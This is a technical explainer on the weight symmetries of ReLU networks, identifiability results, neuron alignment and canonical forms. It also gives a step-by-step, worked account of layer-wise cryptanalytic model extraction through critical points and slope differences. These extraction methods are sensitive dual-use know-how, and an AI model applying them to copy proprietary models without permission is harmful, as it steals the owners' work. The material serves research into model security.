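# Permutation and Scaling Ambiguities in Extracted Neural Networks, and How Neurons Are Aligned So That Recovered Weights Can Be Reused

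## Why different weights can compute the same function

Permutation and scaling ambiguities are two ways in which a neural network's weights can differ without changing the function it computes. The neurons of a layer can be in a different order, or a neuron can produce larger outputs that the next layer scales back down. These ambiguities matter when someone reconstructs a network from the outside, because the recovered neurons come in an arbitrary order and at arbitrary scales. A recovered layer that is otherwise correct can therefore produce wrong answers when it is connected to a layer from another source.

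This kind of reconstruction is called model extraction. Usually, an attacker who cannot see a network's weights tries to copy it by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The network under attack is the target model (also called the victim or oracle), and the copy is the extracted model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies the attacker's possible goals by how much of the target the copy has to reproduce. Task accuracy requires only that the copy be good at the same task. Fidelity requires it to agree with the target, including its mistakes, on inputs of some chosen kind. Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input. Exact extraction requires every weight to be identical. The paper dismisses this last goal as a strawman because, for the common type of network described below, inputs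 and outputs do not contain enough information to determine a single set of weights.

Computers round numbers, so in practice, checking whether two networks give the same output requires a tolerance. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of that set.

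### Layers, neurons and a small example

A fully connected network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and, except in the last layer, applies an activation function to each entry. The most important activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each entry in a hidden layer's output is computed by one neuron.

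Each hidden neuron has weights in two matrices. Its incoming weights form a row of its own layer's matrix and, together with its bias, determine its output for a given input. Its outgoing weights form a column of the next layer's matrix and determine how that output affects each neuron there. The permutation and scaling ambiguities both arise because the row and column can be changed together in ways that leave the network's function the same.

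An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) and bias 0, and the second has incoming weights (3, −1) and bias 1. Their outgoing weights are 2 and 1, and the output bias is 0. On the input (2, 1), the first neuron computes 1·2 + 2·1 + 0 = 4 and the second computes 3·2 − 1·1 + 1 = 6. Both values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2·4 + 1·6 = 14.

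### The two symmetries

Permutation symmetry means that reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, and reordering the next layer's columns to match, leaves the function unchanged. In the example this turns the sum 2·4 + 1·6 into 1·6 + 2·4. For the general case, let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so that PᵀP is the identity. ReLU treats every entry alike and looks at no other entry, so it makes no difference whether one reorders a list before or after applying it: ReLU(Pz) = P ReLU(z). A network with first layer PW₁, Pb₁ and second-layer weights W₂Pᵀ therefore computes

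W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁),

and the unchanged output bias completes the original function.

Scaling symmetry means that one can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and again leave the function unchanged. The reason is that max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) whenever c is above zero, or ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Every neuron can have its own factor. With the factors on the diagonal of a matrix D, the proof has the same shape as before:

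W₂D⁻¹ ReLU(DW₁x + Db₁) = W₂D⁻¹D ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁).

A negative c breaks the identity, which gives attackers a separate problem with the sign of each neuron.

Reordering and rescaling the neurons of the example network together also produces an equivalent copy. The second neuron moves to first place, and its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 3, giving weights (9, −3) and bias 3. The first neuron moves to second place and is halved, giving weights (0.5, 1) and bias 0. The outgoing weights become 1/3 and 4. On the input (2, 1), the copy's hidden neurons compute 18 and 2 instead of 4 and 6, but the output is still 18/3 + 4·2 = 14. Almost none of the weights and biases in the two networks match, yet the networks compute the same function on every input. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes changes like these as "invisible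 to any black-box attack", meaning an attack that sees only inputs and outputs.

Permutation symmetry holds for more activation functions than scaling symmetry does. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) traces permutation symmetry to the way neurons are connected and scaling symmetry mainly to the choice of activation function. Neurons can be reordered under any activation that treats them all alike. Scaling requires an identity like ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c, so it also works for Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them, but not for the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists the symmetries of other components. A tanh neuron allows a sign flip, and any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between two matrices that have no activation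 between them. This last ambiguity also arises in the output layers of language models.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites the result that ReLU(Sz) = S ReLU(z) holds for all z only if the matrix S is a reordering combined with positive scaling, so ReLU allows no other linear mixing of neurons. The proof below assumes that S is invertible. If z has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the equation implies that column j of S has no negative entries. If z has a 1 in position j, a −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, then for a row of S with entries s and t in those positions, the equation becomes max(0, s − t) = s, which is possible only if s or t is zero. No row can therefore have two non-zero entries, so an invertible S has exactly one positive entry in each row and each column, and zeros everywhere else.

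### The general formula

Nothing in the proofs depends on the network having only one hidden layer. Write W(l) and b(l) for the weights and biases of layer l, number the layers from 1 to L, and choose a permutation matrix P(l) and a positive diagonal matrix D(l) for each. The equivalent network has

W′(l) = D(l) P(l) W(l) P(l−1)ᵀ D(l−1)⁻¹ and b′(l) = D(l) P(l) b(l).

At the input and output, P(0), D(0), P(L) and D(L) are the identity. Suppose that layer l−1 of the new network passes on the original values reordered by P(l−1) and then scaled by D(l−1). The last two factors of W′(l) undo both operations, W(l) acts as in the original network, and D(l) P(l) puts the result into the new order and scale, which ReLU preserves. Since P(L) and D(L) are the identity, the final output matches that of the original network. In the running example, P(1) swaps the two neurons and D(1) has 3 and 1/2 on its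 diagonal.

Some authors write the scaling and the permutation in the other order, but *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) shows that both conventions describe the same set of equivalent networks. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) defines equivalent parameters with essentially this formula.

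The user of a network fixes the order and scale of its inputs and outputs. Pixels arrive in a known order, class scores leave in a known order, and doubling an output changes the function. An attacker therefore faces permutation and scaling ambiguities only in the hidden layers.

Other architectures restrict this freedom somewhat. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) work through two of them in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over a whole image, so one can reorder or rescale a filter's entire output map (a channel) but not single positions within it. A residual block adds its input to its output through a shortcut. For the addition to make sense, the channels at the output must keep the order and scale of those at the input, so only the channels inside the block can be reordered or rescaled.

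### How much is ambiguous

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders and n free scales, so the example has two of each. Deng and colleagues put the number of orders for a layer of 128 neurons at about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that the numbers for several hidden layers multiply. Each scale can be any positive number, which reduces the number of independent parameters by one. The example network has nine weights and biases, so its function depends on at most seven independent quantities.

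Alignment means finding the order and scales that express two sets of weights in the same coordinates. The number of possible orders, n!, is a poor guide to how hard this is, because an attacker with an exact copy to compare against doesn't have to try each order. Comparing each of 128 neurons in one list with each of 128 in the other takes 16,384 comparisons, and a match in direction also gives the scale. Alignment is harder when the attacker has nothing to compare with, or when the match is only approximate.

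### Three kinds of reuse

Whether the ambiguity causes any practical harm depends on what the attacker wants to do with the weights.

An attacker can run the whole extracted model without aligning it to the target, because its layers share one set of coordinates. In the copy, the outgoing weights 1/3 and 4 already cancel the factors 3 and 1/2. Jagielski and colleagues point out that any functionally equivalent copy is enough for follow-up attacks, such as inspecting what the internal layers represent. Recovering a network from the first layer onwards produces this consistency automatically. In the attack by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker measures each new layer through the layers already extracted, so the inverse of a wrong positive factor in one layer appears in the next.

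The case is different when an attacker joins layers obtained separately. Suppose the attacker connects the first layer of the copy to the second layer of the original. The correct output for the input (2, 1) is 14.

| Correction to the copy's first layer | Values it passes on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 and 2 | 38 |
| Order only | 2 and 18 | 22 |
| Scales only | 6 and 4 | 16 |
| Order and scales | 4 and 6 | 14 |

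Each correction is of little use without the other. Correcting only the scales happens to come fairly close on this input, but on (1, 0) the same half-corrected network outputs 9 instead of the original's 6.

Layers from different extractions can be joined without knowing the target's own neuron order, which is arbitrary. Suppose the first layer comes from an extraction that reordered and scaled the target's hidden values h by a matrix A, and the second from one that did so by a matrix B. The first layer then outputs Ah, but the second needs Bh as input. Inserting BA⁻¹ between them converts Ah to Bh, and this product is also a reordering with positive scales. The attacker needs to find only this product, not A or B separately, at each place where layers from different sources meet.

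The remaining case is combining or comparing an extracted model with another model. Averaging the weights of two networks is a common way to merge them. Averaging the example network with its equivalent copy, entry by entry, gives hidden rows (5, −0.5) and (1.75, 0) with biases 1.5 and 0.5, and outgoing weights 7/6 and 2.5. On the input (2, 1), this average produces about 22.8, although both of the networks being averaged produce 14. If the two are aligned first, their average is the original network. Comparing the unaligned weights entry by entry is also misleading, because it finds differences as large as 8 between two networks that always give the same output.

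Independently trained models may have no perfect alignment. Networks trained on the same data from different random starts compute similar functions but end up far apart in weight space. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports recent work suggesting that they may be close once their neurons are reordered. Reordering can't make the weights match exactly, because the networks compute different functions.

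### Canonical forms and their weakness

An obvious remedy is to choose one representative, called a canonical form, from each class of equivalent weight settings and convert every network to the representative of its class. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) defines this conversion as one whose result belongs to the same class as the original network and is the same for every member of that class.

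Converting the scales is simple. Starting at the first hidden layer, Kutomanov divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, multiplies its outgoing weights by that length, and repeats this for each later hidden layer. The output layer's weights are multiplied by the lengths from the last hidden layer but are not normalised, because no later layer could compensate for the change. Every hidden neuron then has an incoming weight vector of length one, except those whose incoming weights are all zero, which can't be normalised.

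In the original example network, the neurons' incoming weight vectors have lengths √5 and √10. After normalising, the neurons have incoming weights of roughly (0.447, 0.894) and (0.949, −0.316), biases 0 and 0.316, and outgoing weights 4.472 and 3.162. Normalising the equivalent copy gives the same two neurons in the opposite order. Sorting by bias puts both networks in the same order, so all their weights and biases match. Two networks with the same canonical form always compute the same function, but networks that compute the same function can have different canonical forms because some networks have further redundancies, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows.

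This works well for exact copies, but extracted weights usually carry some error, which affects normalising and sorting differently. Normalising is stable as long as the incoming weights are not close to zero, since a slightly wrong vector then has a slightly wrong direction. Sorting can fail completely. Kutomanov reviews sorting by weights, by biases and by statistics of how often or how strongly neurons respond, and finds that with all of them, a tiny change can reverse the order of two neurons with nearly equal values, which swaps the positions of two whole neurons.

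According to a theorem in *ArrowFlow* (2026), a sorted order stays the same as long as every value is off by less than half the smallest gap between any two values. That gap shrinks quickly as a layer gets more neurons. If the sorting values of n neurons were spread at random over an interval of length one, the smallest gap would average 1/(n² − 1). For 128 neurons that is about 0.00006, so errors of 0.00003 could change the order somewhere in the layer. An attack that recovers weights to many decimal places can be accurate enough to keep the order, but the weights of a copy trained to imitate the target, or of a model its owner has trained further, generally differ from the original by too much.

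A better sorting rule would change where the discontinuity occurs but would not remove it. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no continuous canonical form exists for reordering two or more vectors with two or more entries each. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), equal biases and equal outgoing weights, and both incoming vectors are gradually rotated by 180 degrees. Each neuron ends with the weights the other started with, so the pair must have the same canonical form as at the start. But a continuous canonical form would have followed each neuron along its path and ended with the two exchanged, so the order must jump somewhere during the rotation.

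Sorting single numbers avoids this problem because two values are equal when they cross, so the sorted list doesn't jump. Neurons with equal sorting values can still differ in all their other entries, so swapping them can cause a jump. Dictionary-style sorting compares vectors by their first entry and uses later entries only to break ties. Sverdlov and colleagues identify its worst case, in which n distinct vectors share the same first entry and arbitrarily small errors can put them in any of the n! orders.

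Sorting neurons by bias can confuse two whose biases are almost the same, but comparing their full weight vectors with those of a second network makes them easy to tell apart. Kutomanov observes that most of the more advanced methods therefore align two networks with each other instead of putting each network's neurons in a standard order.

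## When order and scale are all that cannot be recovered

If reordering and rescaling hidden neurons are the only changes that preserve a network's function, an attacker who recovers the function exactly also recovers the weights, up to order and scale. Researchers call such weights identifiable. The weights of the example network from the previous section are identifiable, as a test below confirms, but those of many networks are not.

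### Sigmoid and tanh networks

The first theorems were about S-shaped activation functions. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann gave conditions under which the weights of a minimal network (one for which no smaller network computes the same function) are essentially unique. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved a theorem about deep tanh networks. As Bona-Pellissier and colleagues summarise it, if two such networks compute the same function and their weights meet a few conditions that fail only in exceptional cases, they have the same architecture and the same weights, except for reordering and sign flips.

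The sign flip comes from the identity tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Negating a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. For the logistic sigmoid σ, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the same negation also requires adding a constant to the next layer's bias. A tanh layer with two neurons has 2 orders and 4 choices of sign, so it has 8 equivalent settings, whereas a ReLU layer has infinitely many.

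Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* that complete classifications of this kind have relied on analytic activation functions, which are smooth in a strong sense. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it needs different arguments, most of which use the kink.

### What the kinks give away

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, and its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. The inputs at which a neuron switches form its boundary. First-layer boundaries are flat, and in the example network they are the lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0. Each line determines its neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor, which can be positive or negative.

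A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. Suppose a neuron in a second hidden layer adds the example's two hidden values and subtracts 10. Where both first-layer neurons are active, its boundary is 4x₁ + x₂ = 9. Where only the second is active, it is 3x₁ − x₂ = 9. The two lines meet on the first neuron's boundary, at (18/7, −9/7). Their coefficients differ by (4, 1) − (3, −1) = (1, 2), which is the first neuron's incoming weight vector times the weight connecting it to the later neuron, here 1. The bend therefore gives the connecting weight, up to the later neuron's own scale.

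David Rolnick and Konrad Körding proved a theorem based on this observation in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. They assume that the function's slope changes visibly at every boundary, and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross. Then, for all networks outside a set of zero volume, a boundary bends exactly where it crosses one from an earlier layer. The bends give the order of the layers, and the boundaries together determine the hidden weights and biases up to permutation and scaling.

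Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that this result rules out a second set of weights only if that set also satisfies the assumptions about boundaries. A network that violates them could still compute the same function.

Other theorems cover particular shapes of network. In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output has weight settings whose function no other generic setting shares, apart from reordered and rescaled versions. Generic settings are those without exact coincidences, such as three lines through one point, and they make up almost all of the weight space. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* covers architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

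Nobody can check a function on every input, so Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a sufficient condition under which two networks that agree on a limited set of inputs must have equivalent weights. The networks then agree on all other inputs too.

### Products along paths

Stock and Gribonval describe a network in a way that removes the scales. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. For a path that starts at a hidden neuron's bias, they multiply the bias by the weights that follow, and an output bias counts as a path by itself.

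In the example network, the path from the first input through the second hidden neuron has the product 3 · 1 = 3. In the rescaled copy from the previous section, the weights on this path are 9 and 1/3, and their product is again 3. The network has seven path products: 2 and 4 from the two inputs through the first neuron, 3 and −1 through the second, 0 and 1 from the hidden biases, and 0 from the output bias. Adding up the paths through active neurons gives the function. Where both neurons are active, it is (2 + 3)x₁ + (4 − 1)x₂ + 1, which equals 14 at (2, 1), as before.

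Path products don't determine the signs of the weights. Negating the second neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves every product unchanged, but it makes the neuron active on the wrong side of its boundary, and the output at (2, 1) falls from 14 to 8. Stock and Gribonval prove that the products and the signs together determine the weights up to scaling if every hidden neuron has at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight. Reordering the neurons only relabels the paths, so the order remains ambiguous.

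For networks with one hidden layer, they also give an exact test. The function's values on some bounded set of inputs determine the weights, up to order and scale, if and only if two conditions hold:

- No neuron's incoming weights and bias are a multiple of another's. Neurons that violate this are called twins.
- For every group of hidden neurons, adding up the path products through the group, separately for each pair of input and output, leaves at least one sum that is not zero.

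The example network meets the conditions because its neurons are not twins and the sums are (2, 4) for the first neuron, (3, −1) for the second and (5, 3) for the two together.

A function of one variable shows why the test needs the condition on sums:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.

Both sides are networks with two hidden neurons and boundaries at 0 and 1, but the neurons in the right-hand network are active on the opposite sides of their boundaries. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, flipping a neuron changes the function by a linear term. Here the path products are −1 and 1, so the two linear terms cancel except for a constant, which the output bias absorbs. The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites a result that networks with one hidden layer have no extra symmetries unless two neurons share a boundary. The neurons in this example have different boundaries, so having different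 boundaries cannot be enough by itself to rule out extra symmetries.

Ramakrishnan found a similar case with two inputs and three hidden neurons, which contradicts a lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*. The neurons' incoming weights, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero and their outgoing weights are all 1, so all three neurons can flip at once. Ramakrishnan also proves that, with one hidden layer, there are weights without extra symmetries arbitrarily close to any given weights, so a small change to the weights can remove such cancellations.

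### Nearly every architecture has identifiable weights

In May 2026 Grillo and Montúfar proved that a fully connected ReLU architecture has a non-empty open set of identifiable weight settings if its input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Nearly all such architectures meet this condition. "Open" means that any small enough change to a setting in the set gives another setting in the set. These settings are identifiable among all weight settings of the same architecture, including the exceptional ones that earlier theorems left out.

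The result also determines the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. Differentiating the outputs on a finite list of inputs with respect to every weight and bias gives a matrix, and the functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have for any choice of inputs and weights. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The difference comes entirely from the free scales, one per hidden neuron. Reordering does not reduce the dimension, because a layer has only finitely many orders.

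For the example network this gives 9 − 2 = 7, so the upper limit from the previous section is exact. Seven is also the number of path products. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 101,770 parameters and a functional dimension of 101,642.

The proof assumes generic weights. An outsider can see a boundary only where it leaves a kink in the function, because a later layer with no active neurons can hide the effects of earlier layers. Grillo and Montúfar show that all generic networks with the same function have the same pattern of visible kinks. Where two boundaries from different layers cross, the pattern also shows which one belongs to the later layer. They record each such crossing as an arrow from the earlier boundary to the later one, and in any generic network with the same function, these arrows must also run from earlier layers to later ones.

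If all boundaries are visible in some part of the input space, and each crosses every boundary of the neighbouring layers there, the kinks and arrows imply that any other generic network with the same function must also meet these conditions. This closes the gap in Rolnick and Körding's argument for generic networks. Their reconstruction then gives both networks the same hidden weights, except perhaps for signs in the last hidden layer. Those signs must also match, because flipping neurons there would add a linear term to the function, and with generic weights that term can't cancel.

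To show that every architecture has such a network, Grillo and Montúfar build one layer by layer. The first layer's boundaries cut a bounded region into nearly parallel slabs, with at least one neuron active at every point so that the layer's output is not constant on any slab. They then find a boundary for the next layer that crosses all of the first layer's boundaries, place the boundaries of all that layer's neurons close to it, and repeat the process inside one of the slabs. Small changes to the weights preserve the crossings, so the construction produces an open set of such networks.

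The last step deals with non-generic weights. Such weights satisfy additional equations, so the functions they produce form a set of lower dimension. Excluding all weights that compute any of those functions still leaves an open set of weights.

The argument fails if a layer has only one neuron. Everything after that layer depends on a single number, so later boundaries can't cross in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures of this kind have no identifiable weights.

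### An open set is not every network

An open set can be a small part of the weight space, and the theorem gives no indication of its size. An attacker therefore can't conclude that a particular target is identifiable just because its architecture has identifiable weights.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, estimate the size in one case: networks with two hidden layers, of widths n₁ and n₂, in which n₁ is at least two and no larger than the number of inputs. Within a ball around zero in weight space, the identifiable share lies between

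1 − n₂ · 2^(−n₁) − n₁ · 2^(−n₁n₂) and (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂.

If both widths are 2, the share is between 37.5% and about 77%. If both are 10, it is between about 99.0% and 99.5%. The second hidden layer receives only non-negative numbers, so a neuron there is certain to be redundant if its incoming weights and bias all have the same sign. The share rises with width because this becomes unlikely when there are many weights.

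*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* reports experiments with randomly initialised networks in which the estimated probability of having no redundancy beyond permutation and scaling fell towards zero as depth increased, and rose towards one as width and input dimension increased together. Training could make such redundancy more or less common.

### Redundancies beyond order and scale

Researchers call the remaining redundancies hidden symmetries. Like order and scale, they make no difference to an attacker who only runs the copy, but they can cause errors when someone compares weights or joins layers that were obtained separately. In the examples below, y₁ and y₂ are outputs of a hidden layer, so they are never negative.

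**Dead neurons.** A neuron in the next layer that computes −y₁ − y₂ − 1 before activation is never active. Its outgoing weights can take any value, and its incoming weights can change as long as it stays inactive. Queries cannot detect it, so a copy may lack it or have an unrelated neuron instead, and a comparison has to leave it out. A first-layer neuron with non-zero incoming weights is active for some inputs, but possibly for none that are permitted. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ − 3 is dead for every valid query.

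**Duplicated neurons.** The first neuron of the example network has an outgoing weight of 2. Replacing it with two copies whose outgoing weights sum to 2, such as 0.5 and 1.5 or 5 and −3, leaves the network's output unchanged. Both copies have the same boundary, so an attacker who works from boundaries finds one neuron with weight 2. A one-to-one comparison then leaves one of the target's two copies unmatched and shows a wrong outgoing weight for the other.

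**Neurons that are always active.** A neuron that computes y₁ + 2y₂ + 1 is positive for every possible input, so its ReLU has no effect. If its outgoing weight is 1, raising its bias to 3 and lowering the next layer's bias by 2 does not change the network's output. A network can also replace one such neuron with the sum of two. Suppose A = y₁ + 2y₂ + 1 goes to one output and B = 2y₁ + y₂ + 1 goes to another. A different network can compute A + B = 3y₁ + 3y₂ + 2 in place of A and subtract B at the first output. No reordering or rescaling turns the weights (3, 3) into (1, 2) or (2, 1), so the comparison fails although both networks are correct. Joining layers from the two networks would require a matrix that mixes the two neurons, whereas a permutation with positive scales is normally enough.

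Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe a redundancy that arises only when layers are combined. Let y₁ = ReLU(x₁), and let the only neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(y₁ − y₂ − 1). This neuron is inactive whenever x₁ is below 1, so the kink in y₁ at x₁ = 0 never appears in the output. Replacing y₁ with ReLU(x₁ + 0.5) and the bias −1 with −1.5 leaves the function unchanged. The resulting copy has the target's weights but different biases. They also construct networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. Checking a deep network two layers at a time therefore doesn't establish that the whole network is identifiable.

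Removing dead neurons and merging duplicated ones gives a smaller network with the same function. For ReLU networks, this does not always make the weights identifiable, although Sussmann's result for minimal networks might suggest that it would. Grillo and Montúfar consider architectures with at least two hidden layers, all widths at least two, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. They prove that each of these has an open set of weight settings that are minimal but still belong to a continuous family with the same function. Their construction uses a pair of always-active neurons like A and B. One neuron can't replace the pair, because the two outputs need two independent combinations of y₁ and y₂. The same architecture therefore has one open set of identifiable weights and another of weights that are not identifiable, even though no neuron in them is superfluous.

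A copy that only approximates the original network's function need not have similar weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof for networks with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, which constructs a sequence of networks whose outputs converge uniformly to zero while their weights grow without limit, whichever equivalent weights one chooses. Even near-perfect agreement on outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights can be aligned.

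Comparing the functions directly avoids these difficulties and is sometimes feasible. For generic networks with two hidden layers, where the first hidden layer is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two sets of weights compute the same function.

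## Extracting a network layer by layer from its numerical outputs

Identifiability theorems assume a network's function is fully known, but an attacker has only its outputs for a finite number of queries. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues described how to recover a network with one hidden layer from its gradients, the slopes of the output along each input. Jagielski and colleagues turned this into a working attack that estimates the slopes from ordinary outputs. Rolnick and Körding extended the theory to deep networks, but their implementation recovered at most the first two layers and needed millions of queries even for small networks.

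Carlini and colleagues built on this work in 2020, and most later attacks are based on theirs. They treat the target like a cipher whose secret key is its weights, and recover it one layer at a time. The attack never determines the target's neuron order or scales, but the recovered layers are still compatible with one another.

The attacker must know the architecture, be able to send any input, and receive the complete numerical output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The activation function must be ReLU. Carlini and colleagues consider only the ReLU requirement fundamental, because the attack relies on the function being piecewise linear.

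### Measuring a change in slope

A critical point is an input on a neuron's boundary, where the neuron's value before activation is exactly zero. The neuron contributes to the output on only one side of it. Very close to the critical point, all the other neurons behave the same on both sides. If the attacker subtracts the slopes on one side from those on the other, the other neurons' contributions therefore cancel, which leaves

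change in slope along input i = (incoming weight from input i) × (the neuron's effect on the output).

In a network with one hidden layer, the neuron's effect on the output is its outgoing weight. In a deeper network, the effect combines all the active paths from the neuron to the output. The attacker doesn't know this effect, but it is the same for each of the neuron's inputs, so dividing one measurement by another cancels it and leaves the ratio of two incoming weights.

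The example network computes 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1). At the input (2, −1), its first neuron is at zero and its second has the value 8. Just to the right of this point, where the first neuron is active, the output's slopes along the two inputs are 5 and 3. Just to the left, they are 3 and −1. The differences are 2 and 4, which are the incoming weights 1 and 2 multiplied by the outgoing weight 2. The ratio of these differences shows that the incoming weights are proportional to (1, 2). The bias must bring the first neuron's value to zero at this point, and since 1·2 + 2·(−1) is zero, the bias is zero.

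The attacker can't tell which side is the active one. Subtracting in the other order gives −2 and −4, which have the same ratio. The attacker therefore recovers only a signature, which is the incoming weights and bias up to a common factor of unknown size and sign. A separate procedure is needed to choose the sign, and a wrong choice usually makes it impossible to extract the next layer.

Carlini and colleagues measure the slopes slightly differently to reduce the effect of rounding errors. They step away from the critical point in both directions along each input in turn, which allows much larger steps but gives only the size of each weight, not its sign. For the second neuron, with incoming weights 3 and −1, the measurements are 3 and 1. Stepping along both inputs at once gives 2. Two weights of the same sign would have given 3 + 1 = 4, so these have opposite signs.

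Critical points are easy to find because the slope changes there. The attacker picks a random line through the input space, measures the output and slope at two points on it, and uses them to draw a straight line through each point and calculate where the two lines meet. In the example, suppose x₂ stays at −1 and x₁ runs from 0 to 4. The output is 2 with slope 3 at one end, and 18 with slope 5 at the other. The lines meet at x₁ = 2, at a height of 8. The network's output there is also 8, so the attacker has found a critical point with very few queries. If x₁ instead runs from −2 to 4, the lines meet at x₁ = 0.4, at a height of 0, but the network's output there is 3.2. The interval must then contain more than one critical point, so the attacker splits it and tries again.

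Each query to a network with several outputs returns several measurements. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) put the slopes in a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. Crossing a first-layer neuron's boundary changes this matrix by crᵀ, where r contains the neuron's incoming weights and c its effect on each output. Every row of the change is a multiple of r, so the attacker can combine the rows to reduce rounding error without making more queries. In their experiments, this improved accuracy most clearly when the target network used 32-bit arithmetic.

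### Fitting the output layer

The attacker lists the neurons in the order they turn up and picks a scale for each, for instance by setting its first incoming weight to 1. If the second neuron of the example network turns up first, the extracted hidden layer has the rows (1, −1/3) and (1, 2), with biases 1/3 and 0. The neurons are now in the reverse of their order in the target, and one neuron's incoming weights and bias are a third of their original values, but the attacker has no way of knowing about either change.

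The output layer has no ReLU, so only linear equations remain. The attacker computes the hidden values with the extracted layer, then solves for weights v₁ and v₂ and a bias b that reproduce the target's outputs.

| Input | Hidden values in the copy | Target's output | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 4 | 14 | 2v₁ + 4v₂ + b = 14 |
| (1, 0) | 4/3 and 1 | 6 | (4/3)v₁ + v₂ + b = 6 |
| (0, 2) | 0 and 4 | 8 | 4v₂ + b = 8 |

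The only solution is v₁ = 3, v₂ = 2 and b = 0. In the target, the corresponding outgoing weights are 1 and 2. The fit puts them in the copy's order and triples the weight of the neuron that had shrunk to a third, because no other values give the right outputs. In practice the attacker uses more inputs than there are unknowns and solves by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. Outputs from earlier queries are enough for this fit.

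### Why deeper layers also fit

The same thing happens at each hidden layer. Let h be the target's hidden values at layer l−1. The copy's values at that layer are h′ = D(l−1) P(l−1) h, where P(l−1) and D(l−1) describe the order and scales the attacker happened to choose. Reversing this gives h = P(l−1)ᵀ D(l−1)⁻¹ h′. A neuron in layer l with incoming weights w (written as a row) and bias b therefore has the value

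wh + b = (w P(l−1)ᵀ D(l−1)⁻¹) h′ + b.

The attacker can calculate h′ but not h, so the row that fits the measurements is the one in brackets. It contains the target's weights in the copy's order, each divided by the copy's scale for the neuron it comes from. The measurements leave one factor free for the whole row. The attacker's choice of that factor becomes the neuron's entry in D(l), and its place in the list determines its row in P(l). Putting all the rows together gives

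W′(l) = D(l) P(l) W(l) P(l−1)ᵀ D(l−1)⁻¹,

which is the general formula for the weights of an equivalent network. At the output layer the attacker fits actual output values, which have a fixed order and scale, so P(L) and D(L) are the identity and the copy computes the target's function. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, state the result for single weights: if neuron k in one layer has the factor cₖ and neuron j in the next has the factor cⱼ, the extracted weight between them is the true one multiplied by cⱼ/cₖ.

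The second-layer neuron in the example adds the two hidden values and subtracts 10. The input (2, 1) is a critical point of this neuron, since 4 + 6 − 10 = 0. In the copy, the hidden values at that input are 2 and 4, so the matching row is (3, 1) with bias −10, since 3·2 + 1·4 − 10 = 0. If the attacker again sets the first weight to 1, the row becomes (1, 1/3) with bias −10/3, and the next layer will make up for the factor of 1/3.

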